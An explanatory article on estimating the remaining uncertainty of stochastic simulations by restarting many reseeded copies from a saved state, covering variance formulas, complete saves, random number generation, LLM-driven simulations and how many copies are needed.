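# Measuring forecast uncertainty by restarting a simulation many times from a saved state

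## Restarting a simulation to measure uncertainty

A stochastic simulation is a computer model that uses random numbers to decide part of what happens. A model of an epidemic, for example, moves forward in small steps of time and draws random numbers to decide who infects whom at each step. Two runs from the same starting point will therefore usually end differently. To measure how uncertain the outcome still is partway through a run, researchers save the simulation at that point and continue it many times with fresh random numbers. The further apart the continuations end, the more uncertain the outcome was when the run was saved. The standard deviation of the results, which is roughly the typical distance between a single result and the average, measures this remaining uncertainty.

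Epidemic modellers use repeated runs to study how well anyone could forecast an outbreak. *Prediction and predictability of global epidemics*, a 2005 study of diseases that travel along airline routes, considers a forecast reasonable when runs with the same start but different random events give similar results. Weather centres also run their models repeatedly, though they vary the starting conditions slightly as well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes 51 runs. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) simulated posts spreading over a network like Twitter's, with 1,000 runs for each combination of first user and contagiousness, to find out how much of a post's success was luck. To test language models as forecasters, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) restarts each simulated world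 1,000 times, counts how often an event happens, and compares that frequency with the probability the model gave.

A real epidemic can't be restarted. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) write in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* that "We only ever observe a single epidemic". We therefore can't tell from the record of what happened how differently it might have gone. Comparing many historical outbreaks would mix the effects of chance with those of different decades, populations and pathogens. Restarting a simulation removes these differences, but the result describes the model and applies to the world only as far as the model is right.

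### The terms, and a small example

In a simple example, a walker starts at zero on a line and takes 100 steps. Before each step, a fair coin flip decides whether the step is +1 or −1. The outcome is the walker's position after step 100.

The *state* of a simulation is everything the program needs in order to continue, apart from the random numbers it has not yet drawn. For the walk, that is two numbers, the current position and the count of steps so far, because the walker's route does not affect what follows. Most simulations need far more. In the epidemic model of *Information content of contact-pattern representations and predictability of epidemic outbreaks* (Holme, 2015), the state consists of who is susceptible, infectious or recovered, and when each infectious person caught the disease. The state can also include things that no observer inside the simulated world would see. In *CivWorldBench*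 (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting test built on a strategy game, it includes the computer players' personality traits and their attitudes to one another.

A *snapshot* is the simulation's state saved at a chosen moment. A *copy* (also called a branch, replay, continuation or member) is one continuation of the simulation from the snapshot with its own random numbers. All the copies from one snapshot make up an *ensemble*. The *horizon* is the time between the snapshot and the moment when the researcher reads off the outcome. If one saves the walk after step 60, the horizon is 40 steps. The start of a run also counts as a snapshot, so repeating a whole simulation is a special case of restarting from a snapshot. For example, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses data from 30 runs of an artificial discussion forum whose members are language models,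 with identical settings and different random numbers.

Computers rarely use true randomness for this. An algorithm turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Copies started from the same snapshot differ because they use different seeds. The snapshot and the seed together determine everything a copy will do, so another researcher can reproduce it exactly.

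Finally, the *spread* is the standard deviation of the outcome across the copies of one snapshot. Each step of the walk has mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and the variances of independent steps add up. With $n$ steps left, the end point therefore has variance $n$ and spread $\sqrt{n}$. A snapshot at the start has a spread of 10. After step 60 the spread is $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3, and after step 90 it is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. The spread shrinks more slowly than the walk proceeds, so after 60 per cent of the steps it has fallen by only 37 per cent.

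### The procedure

Measuring the spread takes five steps.

1. Run the simulation up to the moment of interest.
2. Save the state.
3. Start $N$ copies from the snapshot, each with a new seed.
4. Let every copy run to the horizon and record one number from it, the outcome.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the $N$ numbers.

*Time evolution of predictability of epidemics on networks* (Holme and Takaguchi, 2014) uses restarts to measure uncertainty about the final size of an outbreak. Holme and Takaguchi simulated a disease on artificial networks of 2,500 people, in which an infectious person can infect neighbours and later recovers for good. At every time step of a run, they started 1,000 new runs from the current state and calculated the standard deviation of the final number of people infected. They repeated this for at least 2,000 original runs and averaged the results. A standard deviation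 of zero means that the final size is perfectly predictable, which is always the case once the outbreak has died out.

In the language of probability, the copies are draws from $P(Y \mid S)$, the distribution of the outcome $Y$ given the saved state $S$. It helps to see why. Li and colleagues write one turn of their game as

$$S_{t+1} = T(S_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at turn $t$, $a_t$ stands for the players' actions, $u_t$ for the random draws of that turn, and $T$ for the rules of the game. The computer players choose their actions according to what they can observe of the state, so once somebody has fixed the starting state and the rules, only the draws $u_t$ can make one copy end differently from another. Each new seed supplies a new series of draws and hence one value of $Y$ from the distribution. If the copies end at $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the estimates of the mean and the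 standard deviation of that distribution are

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ corrects for the copies lying a little closer to their own average than to the true mean. Suppose the walker stands at 8 after step 60 and five copies end at 4, 16, 6, 12 and 2. Their mean is 8, and the squared deviations are 16, 64, 4, 16 and 36. Dividing their sum, 136, by $N-1=4$ gives 34, so $s$ is about 5.8. The exact value is 6.3. This example only illustrates the calculation, since a reliable estimate needs more than five copies.

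Holme and Takaguchi argue that nobody can do better than this distribution if the simulated process is what really drives the disease and the forecaster knows the complete state. Running the process forward from that state already uses all the available information, so the spread is a property of the situation and doesn't depend on anybody's skill. Li and colleagues build the same idea into their test as a "ceiling", the score of an imaginary forecaster who knows the full state and the game's rules but not the random draws to come.

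A formula gave the answer for the walk, so there was no need to run copies. Penn and colleagues derived a similar formula for an epidemic, giving the variance of its future size from a point midway through, given the infections so far. But they had to assume that people stay infectious forever and that infections arrive in the simplest random pattern, and even then the algebra was much heavier than in the rest of their work. No one has such a formula for a strategy game or a city simulator. Running copies is appealing mainly because it doesn't require one.

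### What the spread leaves out

A forecast of a real system can be wrong because of future random events, incomplete knowledge of the system's present state, or errors in the model. The spread among the restarted runs measures only the uncertainty from future random events.

If a forecaster knows that the walker stands at 8 after step 60 and that the coin is fair, her best forecast of the end point is 8. She will typically miss by about 6.3 because 40 coin tosses have not happened yet, and studying the first 60 steps will not help. Chance can add substantially to the uncertainty even when a modeller already allows for other kinds of error. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, Penn and colleagues made a forecast at day 60 that allowed for uncertainty about the infection rate but not for luck in who infects whom. Adding luck made the uncertainty 1.3 times as large. The effects of chance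 also compound in an epidemic, whereas each step of the walk adds the same variance. In one of the epidemics that Penn and colleagues invented, with all parameters known exactly, the second wave was smaller than the first on average but more uncertain, because uncertainty about the first wave carried over into it.

If the forecaster knows that the walker has made 60 steps but not where he is, her best forecast is 0 and her typical miss is 10. Copies that start from the walker's true position still have a spread of 6.3, so the spread understates her error. Holme and Takaguchi studied a similar case by grouping simulated outbreaks that had the same number of infectious people at a given time. Within these groups, the standard deviation of the final size did not fall steadily. It rose again in the middle of the epidemic, because outbreaks of very different final size all pass through a low count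 as they die out. The total of infectious and recovered people was a much better guide, for most settings about as good as the complete state. Small errors in the forecaster's information can still make forecasts much worse. In Martin and colleagues' simulation of Twitter, the best forecast explained about 80 per cent of the variance in how far posts spread when the forecaster's estimate of a post's contagiousness was off by 20 per cent, and under 60 per cent when it was off by 30.

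The model itself may be wrong. Suppose the real coin comes up plus with probability 0.6, while the simulation uses a fair coin. The real walk then drifts by 0.2 per step, or 8 over the last 40 steps, so from position 8 it ends at 16 on average. The copies centre on 8 with a spread of 6.3, as before. Running a million copies would estimate the simulation's mean and spread more precisely, but the mean would still be 8 too low.

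Parameters such as an infection rate can go under either of the last two headings, depending on whether the program reads them from the saved state or has them in its rules. I doubt the label matters much, because all copies share the same value and an error in it does not show up in the differences between them. Modellers in other fields make similar distinctions. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) separates "Monte Carlo uncertainty", which repeated runs reveal, from uncertainty due to estimated parameters and to choices of method. *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models* (2024), a tutorial, separates the random behaviour of the simulated individuals from parameters and initial conditions.

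The spread is a lower limit on real forecast errors if the model is correct, but it may not be if the model is wrong, because a model can contain too much randomness as well as too little. Penn and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities for their own simulated epidemics. Real people's behaviour could add randomness that the model lacks. Real contact networks also limit the routes of transmission, so the model's assumption that anyone can infect anyone makes the outcome look more uncertain than it is.

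### The law of total variance

How does the spread at a snapshot relate to the uncertainty that existed before anyone knew the state? Write $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ for the variance of the outcome when the state is unknown, and call its square root the *unconditional spread*. The law of total variance splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big).$$

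The total variance equals the average variance that remains once the state is known, plus the variance of the expected outcome across states. The first term is the square of the spread from each snapshot, averaged over all the snapshots that might have arisen. Knowing the state removes the second term. For the walk, the unconditional spread is 10, so the total variance is 100.

| Snapshot after step | Spread | Variance still open | Variance that the state explains | Total |
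|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 90 | 3.2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Variances add up in this way but standard deviations do not, so comparing the average spread over several snapshots with the unconditional spread requires averaging the variances and then taking the square root.

By the law of total variance, knowing the current state reduces the variance of a forecast on average, but a particular state can increase it. This doesn't happen in the walk, where every snapshot taken after step 60 has the same spread wherever the walker stands. It can happen with a disease that has a 0.1 probability of getting a foothold in a town. With a foothold, the disease is equally likely to infect 1,000 people or nobody, and without one it infects nobody. Before anyone knows whether there is a foothold, the standard deviation of the number infected is about 218. Runs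 restarted from a snapshot with a foothold have a standard deviation of 500, and runs restarted from a snapshot without one have a standard deviation of 0. The average variance across snapshots is 25,000, compared with a total variance of 47,500.

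## Saving the state and starting the copies

The saved state of the walk is only two numbers, the position and the step count, but leaving out either one makes the results wrong. Suppose a programmer saves the walker's position after step 60 but not the step count. Every copy then starts at 8 with its counter at zero and takes 100 more steps instead of 40, so the spread is 10 instead of 6.3. If she saves the count but not the position, the spread is right but the copies centre on 0 instead of 8. The program doesn't crash in either case, and both results look reasonable.

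### What a complete save contains

Larger simulations offer many more chances to make this mistake. The table lists the parts of the state that a typical social or epidemic simulation needs.

| Part of the state | Example | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Each person's health, money and memories | Copies start with different people |
| Network | Who is in contact with whom | The program builds a new network, and the disease takes other routes |
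| Pending events | A recovery due in three days | The event never happens, or happens at another time |
| Counters | The current step, or days since infection | Everything that depends on timing shifts |
| External inputs | A file of daily temperatures | Copies read the wrong day, or a newer version of the file |

Pending events are easy to overlook because they don't show in a picture of the simulated world. *Toward Social World Models* (2026), a paper on simulated characters, has an example in which one character, A, hands a cup to another. If the save happens during the exchange, while A still holds the cup, and records only who holds what, the exchange is lost and A might keep the cup in the copies. Counters cause similar trouble in an epidemic model where people stay infectious for exactly ten days. If the save lists the infectious people without their dates of infection, someone on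 day nine may get another ten days. The outbreak then grows too large in every copy, so comparing the copies won't reveal the error.

Many simulation tools have a built-in command for saving. In NetLogo, a widely used program for simulating many interacting individuals, one command writes all variables and the state of the random number generator to a text file. It doesn't save the state of open files, so the user has to reopen them after loading. A reopened file starts at its first line. If the model reads one line of rainfall data per step, the user must also skip the lines it has already used, or the copies will get the wrong rainfall data.

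Copying everything in the machine's memory is often safer than listing the variables that seem to matter. In *Variability in Architectural Simulations of Multi-threaded Workloads*, Alameldeen and Wood used a program that simulates an entire 16-processor computer, including its operating system. Its save contains the processors' registers, the memory, the disks and any outstanding interrupts, which are hardware signals that the processors have yet to handle. The simulator can copy all of this without distinguishing the bytes that belong to a database from those that belong to the operating system.

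### New random numbers for each copy

A random number generator has its own state, roughly its position in the sequence it is producing. Someone resuming an interrupted run should save and restore this state along with everything else. Someone starting copies has to replace it right after loading, using a new seed for each copy, which is called *reseeding*. Otherwise the copies draw the same random numbers and end identically, and a careless reader would take the zero spread to mean that the outcome was certain.

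Reseeding does not affect random numbers already drawn and stored. For example, the epidemic model that Lee and colleagues use draws recovery dates in advance, so its saved state includes them. Another program might instead draw a random number each day to decide whether a person recovers. The two programs could produce statistically identical epidemics when run from the start. But copies started from a mid-epidemic snapshot would, on average, vary less in the program that draws ahead, because they would all share the recovery dates already stored. A modeller who thinks that nobody could know those dates should redraw them in each copy.

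The copies also need independent sequences of random numbers. Two copies that draw the same numbers are one copy counted twice. *Parallel Random Number Generation*, part of the documentation for the Python library NumPy, warns against the common habit of adding each copy's number to a base seed. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 copies with base seed 12345, then another 1,000 with base seed 12346. The two batches share 999 seeds, so she has 1,001 different copies but believes she has 2,000.

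Different seeds can still produce similar random numbers if the seeds are close together. The Mersenne Twister, an older generator still in wide use, has a state of 624 numbers. If a program writes the seed into one of them and leaves the others at zero, seeds 12345 and 12346 produce very similar sequences. Scrambling the seed first prevents this, because changing any one binary digit of the seed then flips each digit of the generator's starting state with a probability of about one half. NumPy's tool for this derives as many separate seeds as the user asks for from one base seed. Its developers pessimistically estimate that the probability of any two of $n$ sequences coinciding is about $n^2 \cdot 2^{-128}$. For a million sequences this is about $2^{-88}$, which is negligible. Researchers sometimes deliberately give matching copies in two scenarios the same random numbers, to compare the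 scenarios more precisely.

### Testing a save

Climate modellers have a standard test for whether a saved state is missing anything. CIME's *System Testing* describes it for the software that runs the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate model. The test simulates 11 days and saves the state at day 6, then starts a second run from the save and simulates the remaining five days. The model passes only if the two runs give identical results at day 11. NorESM's *Overview of CIME-CCS system testing* describes a stricter version for the Norwegian Earth System Model, in which the restarted run also uses half as many processors. Passing this version also shows that the results don't depend on how the computer divides the work.

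The same test works for a stochastic simulation if the restarted run restores the old random number generator state instead of using a new seed. The walk saved without its step counter would fail at once. But the test only finds omissions that affect the simulation while the test is running. If a simulated country holds an election in year four and the save leaves out the election date, a test of five simulated days will still pass, so the test is worth running over the full horizon at least once.

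A simpler check is to run the program twice with the same seed. CIME's *Testing Cases* describes a test in which two identical five-day runs must agree bit for bit. If they differ, something other than the seed is affecting the run, which might be the computer's clock, the order in which processors finish their work, or a website the program reads. The equivalent check for copies is to load the snapshot twice, reseed with the same number both times, and compare the final states.

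The history before the snapshot must also be the same in every copy. Some systems create copies by rerunning the simulation from the beginning, so a change meant to apply only after the snapshot can alter the earlier history by mistake. For example, an early version of Lee and colleagues' epidemic code started a vaccination campaign on day 0 instead of day 21. None of their reported runs used that version, and they confirmed that the history before the snapshot stayed unchanged in their final runs.

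Copies with different seeds should diverge. If they don't, the new seed isn't reaching the generator, perhaps because the program sets its own seed again after loading. Comparing the copies' whole states is a better test than comparing their outcomes, since all copies of an outbreak that has already died out have the same final size whatever their seeds.

### Copying a city and a strategy game

One of the simulators Lee and colleagues used is Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. They ran 15 of its built-in cities without a player and paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, which gave 30 snapshots. At each snapshot, their program saves the engine's memory byte for byte. To start each copy, it restores those bytes, reseeds the random number generator and runs the city for up to ten more game years. A ten-year run takes about 110 milliseconds on one processor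 core, so 1,000 copies of one snapshot take less than two minutes, and all 30,000 copies take just under an hour.

A bug in the original engine interfered with this by reseeding the random number generator from the computer's clock each time the engine loaded a city. Such a bug is hard to notice from the results because the copies still diverge as they should, but no copy can be rerun exactly. Several copies can also get the same seed. If the clock counted whole seconds and each copy took 110 milliseconds, about nine copies in a row would start with the same seed and end identically. Lee and colleagues fixed this bug and another that crashed the engine, so the city, the seed and the number of turns now determine a run completely. When they reran all 30 snapshots, they reproduced every value in their archive.

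The archive gives the range of seeds but not which seed produced which value, and for yes-or-no events it holds only the number of copies in which each event happened. Someone who wanted to know whether floods and plane crashes tend to happen in the same copies would have to rerun the simulation. Rerunning Micropolis takes little computing, but storing the seed next to each outcome would make this unnecessary and generally takes almost no space.

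Lee and colleagues ran copies of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of Civilization, from the game's own save files. They played eight games to turn 60, each with five computer-controlled civilizations, then ran 1,000 copies from each save to turn 210. The 8,000 copies ran on 27 rented machines, 600 at a time, and took about three hours. Each copy took roughly 13 minutes, about 7,000 times as long as a copy of a Micropolis city.

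They kept a save file for every turn of every copy, 92 GB in all. Final scores alone would have taken almost no space, but the full record let them decide afterwards what to measure. They used the same 8,000 copies to generate 23,241 candidate yes-or-no questions, such as whether one civilization would capture a city from another by turn 150. They read the answers from the save files, not from the program that displays the game to a player. As a check, they read 6,080,000 values from the files in two independent ways and found no mismatches.

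### Discarded copies

Five Freeciv copies stopped before turn 210 with all civilizations still alive, and each stopped at the same turn again when Lee and colleagues reran it. They classed these as program failures and replaced each with a copy that had a new seed. In two more copies, the computer-controlled civilization through which their software observed the game was eliminated, at turns 117 and 178. They replaced these too, so that every copy would run to turn 210.

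The two kinds of replacement have different effects. Eliminating a civilization is an ordinary event in the game, and a copy in which it happens is a legitimate draw from the distribution of outcomes. Throwing such copies away changes what the ensemble estimates, from $P(Y \mid S)$ to

$$P(Y \mid S,\ \text{the observer survives}).$$

A crash that recurs with the same seed depends on what happened in that particular game. If the program tends to fail during very large wars, replacing crashed copies removes large wars from the ensemble. Five crashes are too few to show such a pattern.

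Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and calculate its maximum effect. Replacing one of 1,000 copies changes the estimated probability of an event by at most 0.001. The limit is higher for conditional probabilities, which use only the copies in which some other event happened. If 100 copies qualify, one replacement can change the estimate by 0.01. Three of the seven replacements occurred in the same game, so the limit for an unconditional probability in that game is 0.003.

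They also replaced a ninth game with a different starting game after the observing civilization died out in 3.1 per cent of its copies. This does not affect the estimates for the other games, but it makes the collection of games less varied, because games in which the observer was at real risk were less likely to be included.

Keeping that game and discarding its 3.1 per cent of copies might have been worse, because a few extreme copies can have a large effect on a standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observing civilization ends with 20 cities on average when it survives, with a standard deviation of 5, and with none when it is eliminated. The variance over all copies is

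$$0.969 \times 5^2 + 0.969 \times 0.031 \times 20^2 \approx 36.2,$$

so the spread is about 6.0. Without the eliminated copies it would be 5, which is 17 per cent too low. The better solution is to record zero cities for an eliminated civilization and keep the copy. If a copy crashes and no outcome exists, the researcher can report how many were lost and calculate the result twice, once with the highest plausible values in their place and once with the lowest.

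### Copying a deterministic model

Some simulations use no random numbers, so restarting them from a snapshot gives the same result every time and the spread is zero. Researchers can't reseed these models, so they make the copies differ by slightly changing the starting values. This works for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow until the copies share only their general behaviour.

Climate modellers do this to find out how much of a simulated trend is due to chance variation in the weather. The runs in the Community Earth System Model's Large Ensemble start in 1920 from air temperatures that differ by about $10^{-14}$ degrees, and all receive the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and sunlight. If a difference of that size doubled once a day, it would take about 47 days to reach a full degree, and a difference four times smaller would take only two days longer. The spread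 after a week would therefore mostly reflect the size of the initial change, but after several decades the size would hardly matter. This sensitivity is also why the climate restart tests require identical results, since a rounding error in a save would have the same effect as a deliberate change.

The resulting spread measures the forecast uncertainty that remains when the starting state is known almost perfectly, to about fourteen decimal places. Nobody knows the real atmosphere that well, so ECMWF makes much larger changes to its starting conditions to represent what its forecasters don't know about today's weather.

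Alameldeen and Wood needed copies for a different purpose, comparing designs for computer chips. Designers test an idea by simulating the chip with and without it, often running each version only once because the simulator is deterministic. But a tiny difference in timing can lead the simulated operating system to schedule programs in a different order, after which the two runs have little in common. In one series of runs from the same snapshot, a machine with a memory delay of 84 nanoseconds was 7 per cent faster than one with a delay of 81, although slower memory should make a computer slower.

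To measure this effect, they added a random delay of 0 to 4 nanoseconds each time a processor failed to find data in its main cache, the fast memory close to it, and gave each copy its own seed. These delays were small compared with the 180 nanoseconds it took to fetch data from main memory. Unlike the climate modellers, they disturbed the whole run, not only the start. When they repeated the measurement with delays of 0 or 1 nanosecond, the variability of the running times did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the variability comes from the simulated machine and not from the added noise. Anyone who copies a deterministic model can make the same check by changing the size of the disturbance.

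They then compared two cache designs, one of which was slightly better on average over 20 copies. When they paired each copy of one design with each copy of the other, the worse design performed better in 31 per cent of the pairs, so a researcher who ran each design once would have had a 31 per cent chance of choosing the worse one. Longer runs varied less because each result was an average over more database transactions. The standard deviation fell from 3.3 per cent of the mean for runs of 200 transactions to 1.0 per cent for runs of 1,000. But no number of copies from a single snapshot would have revealed that the average running time differed by more than 16 per cent between snapshots taken after 30,000 and 40,000 transactions.

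### Simulations driven by language models

In some recent simulations a language model decides what each simulated person says or does. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the state of a program built around such a model at round $r$ as

$$S_r = (G,\ C_r,\ M_r,\ \mathrm{Tools}_r,\ E_r),$$

where $G$ is the goal, $C_r$ the conversation so far, $M_r$ the memory and any documents the program has retrieved, $\mathrm{Tools}_r$ the tools it can use, and $E_r$ its surroundings, such as files, databases and the time. To repeat a run exactly, one also needs the state of the random number generator that picks the model's words, the same model and settings, and the same numerical behaviour of the computer.

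A conversation is easy to save because it is just text, but it doesn't restore what the program has already changed in its surroundings. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a testing system that also saves the tools and memory, so a copy inherits those changes. *WhatIf* (2026), a simulator for exploring policies, saves every person's position, decisions, prompt history and current target after each round. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of programs that write software, saves the files and the transcript but not the running processes, so a copy would lack any database server the program had started.

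*SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds most of the state instead of saving it. The system records every action each simulated person takes. To make a copy, it rebuilds the starting population from its seed, then replays the recorded actions without asking the language model again. Each simulated person remembers only a limited number of recent actions, eight by default, so the system can rebuild the memories from the record. Online sources of news and economic data may change between copies, so the system downloads the data before the run, as they stood in the relevant month, and the simulation reads only the stored version.

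Zhang and colleagues use such copies to test interventions. They might continue one copy with a media campaign and another without it, and attribute any difference to the campaign alone because the copies share their population, seed and history. That conclusion is too strong when a language model makes the decisions, because the model generates new answers in both copies after the split, and two copies without a campaign might well differ too. Separating the campaign's effect from chance takes several copies of each kind. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also argues that copies in general need repeats before they can support a causal claim.

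In practice, the answers still vary when a researcher sets the model's *temperature* to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word and draws no random numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

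The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 on a computer, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. This slightly changes the model's scores, which can reverse the ranking of two words that are almost equally probable. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Yuan et al. (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that numerical precision, hardware and software also matter.

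Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS, which develops software for running language models, built on this work in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Researchers can use such software if they run their own model, but usually not if they rent one. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) still treats varying answers as a common problem in November 2026.

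Copies are supposed to differ, so the researcher can still measure a spread at temperature zero. The spread is harder to interpret, though, because the differences come from server traffic, which the researcher neither controls nor records. Copies run at the same moment may also share the same conditions and so resemble one another more than copies run on different days. At a positive temperature, the main source of variation is at least a distribution that the researcher has chosen.

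The restart test needs adapting as well, since the model may not repeat its answers. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* proposes replaying the recorded events from the initial snapshot and checking that the final state matches the original, without requiring the model to produce the same words. This tests the simulated world and the save but not the model. The model can also change during the work. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different results over time, and it includes a code with each answer to help users track such changes. If that code changes partway through an ensemble, the later copies may be continuing a different simulation, and the differences between copies will include the effect of the model change.

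## Deciding how many copies to run

In the earlier example, five copies of the walk gave a spread of 5.8, while the exact value is 6.3. Another five copies would have given a different number, perhaps 4 or 8. The spread of an ensemble is an estimate, and its error shrinks as the researcher adds copies.

Running more copies brings the *standard error of the mean*, $s/\sqrt{N}$, closer to zero. This is the typical error of the copies' average as an estimate of the true mean. More copies do not reduce the uncertainty that the spread measures, because each copy still has 40 coin flips left after step 60. With 1,000 copies of the walk, the standard error is 0.2, so the researcher knows the average end point almost exactly, but a single walk still typically ends 6.3 away from it.

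Mistaking the standard error of the mean for the standard deviation across runs makes a forecast look far too certain. *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs* (Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues, 2011) looked at 33 papers from a 2004 conference on computer models of human thinking and found standard error bars on many of the graphs. Anyone who takes such a bar for the range of likely results underestimates that range by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, which is 10 for 100 runs.

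### The error of the spread

If the outcome follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, the relative error of the spread is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}.$$

The formula comes from the sample variance $s^2$, which has variance $2\sigma^4/(N-1)$, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation. The relative error of $s^2$ is therefore $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. A 10 per cent error in a variance becomes about 5 per cent in its square root, so the relative error of $s$ is about half as large. The table applies this to the walk, whose end point after 40 more steps is close to normal.

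| Copies | Relative error of the spread | Error of the walk's spread (true value 6.3) | Standard error of the walk's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.14 | 0.2 |

Halving the error in the estimated spread takes four times as many copies. For a roughly normal outcome, the error is 10 per cent with the 51 runs of the European weather centre and 13 per cent with the 30 runs of the simulated forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. The formula for this error is only a rough guide below about 25 copies, where the estimates scatter unevenly around the true value, according to the online text *Sampling Distribution of the Standard Deviation*.

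An error of 10 per cent does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an election is nearly decided or wide open, but it does matter when comparing snapshots. The walk's spread is 6.3 after step 60 and 5.5 after step 70, a difference of about 15 per cent. With 50 copies at each snapshot, the ratio of the two estimated spreads has an error of about 14 per cent, so the later snapshot will quite often seem more uncertain. With $N$ copies at each snapshot, the error of the ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, so making the difference twice as large as its error takes about 200 copies at each. Running more copies also leaves less computing time for further snapshots, so it is not always the best use of that time.

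### Outcomes with long tails

The formula is too optimistic for outcomes that are occasionally extreme. The relevant property is the *kurtosis*, written $\kappa$, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few results lie very far out. A function that LeBauer wrote for an ecosystem-modelling package uses the general formula for the variance of the sample variance,

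$$\sigma^4\left(\frac{2}{n-1} + \frac{\kappa - 3}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of copies. For large $n$ the bracket is close to $(\kappa-1)/n$. Taking the square root and halving it, as before, gives the relative error of the spread:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa-1}{n}}.$$

With $\kappa=3$ this reduces to the normal formula. An exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has many small values, a long tail of large ones and a kurtosis of 9. For this distribution the error is $\frac12\sqrt{8/n}$, twice the normal one, so you need four times as many copies for the same precision. With a hundred copies, the error is 14 per cent instead of 7.

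The error can be larger for epidemics, as in the earlier example of a disease that may or may not get a foothold in a town. If the snapshot is taken before the foothold is decided, 5 per cent of the copies end with 1,000 infections and the rest with none. The kurtosis is about 18, and the spread estimated from 100 copies has an error of 21 per cent. Once the disease has its foothold, each copy is equally likely to end with 0 or 1,000 infections, the kurtosis is 1 and the formula gives an error of almost zero. The spread is then 500 people instead of 218, but it is much easier to measure.

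The copies may not reveal that the kurtosis is high. In 36 per cent of ensembles of 20 copies from the early snapshot, no copy has an outbreak, so the spread comes out as zero and the data give no sign of a mistake. Some outcomes have infinite variance, and then the spread never settles, however many copies are run. The old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that, of the two formulas, people generally used the normal one in all cases, although the correct error may be twice as great or more.

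### How often an event happens

Many questions about a simulated world have yes-or-no answers, and the researcher then counts the copies in which the event happens. If its true probability is $q$, the frequency in $n$ copies has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 copies, the standard error of an estimated probability is 0.016 for an event with probability 0.5, which is precise enough for most purposes. For an event with probability 0.015, it is about 0.004, a quarter of the probability itself, so forecasters of rare events need many more copies if they want a small relative error. *SPSC*, a 2019 paper on simulation software, calculates that a predator-prey model needs 3,600 runs at conventional settings and 7,249,285 for a relative error of half a per cent.

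If the event happens in none of the copies, the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. A better approach is to ask how probable the event could be and still fail to appear. The probability that $n$ copies all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An event with a probability above $3/n$ would happen at least once in at least 95 per cent of ensembles of $n$ copies. Lee and colleagues asked 3,000 yes-or-no questions about simulated cities, and 826 of them concerned events that happened in none of the 1,000 copies. Each of those events could still have a probability of up to about 0.003. When an event happens in none of 1,000 copies, the results can't show whether it has a probability of 0.001 or is impossible under the simulation's rules.

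The number of copies affects which questions end up in a test of rare events. Lee and colleagues included a question if the event happened in at least one copy and in at most 5 per cent of them. An event with a true probability of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 1,000 copies. When it does appear, its average frequency is about 0.0016, because the selection excludes ensembles with no hits. The recorded probabilities of the rarest events are therefore somewhat too high on average. In Lee and colleagues' strategy game, at least a tenth of the 300 rare-event questions involve an event that happened in only one of 1,000 copies. One hit in 1,000 is compatible with any probability between roughly 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. Running far more copies would help, but for very rare events it takes less computation to copy in stages, restarting the runs that have come closest to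 the event.

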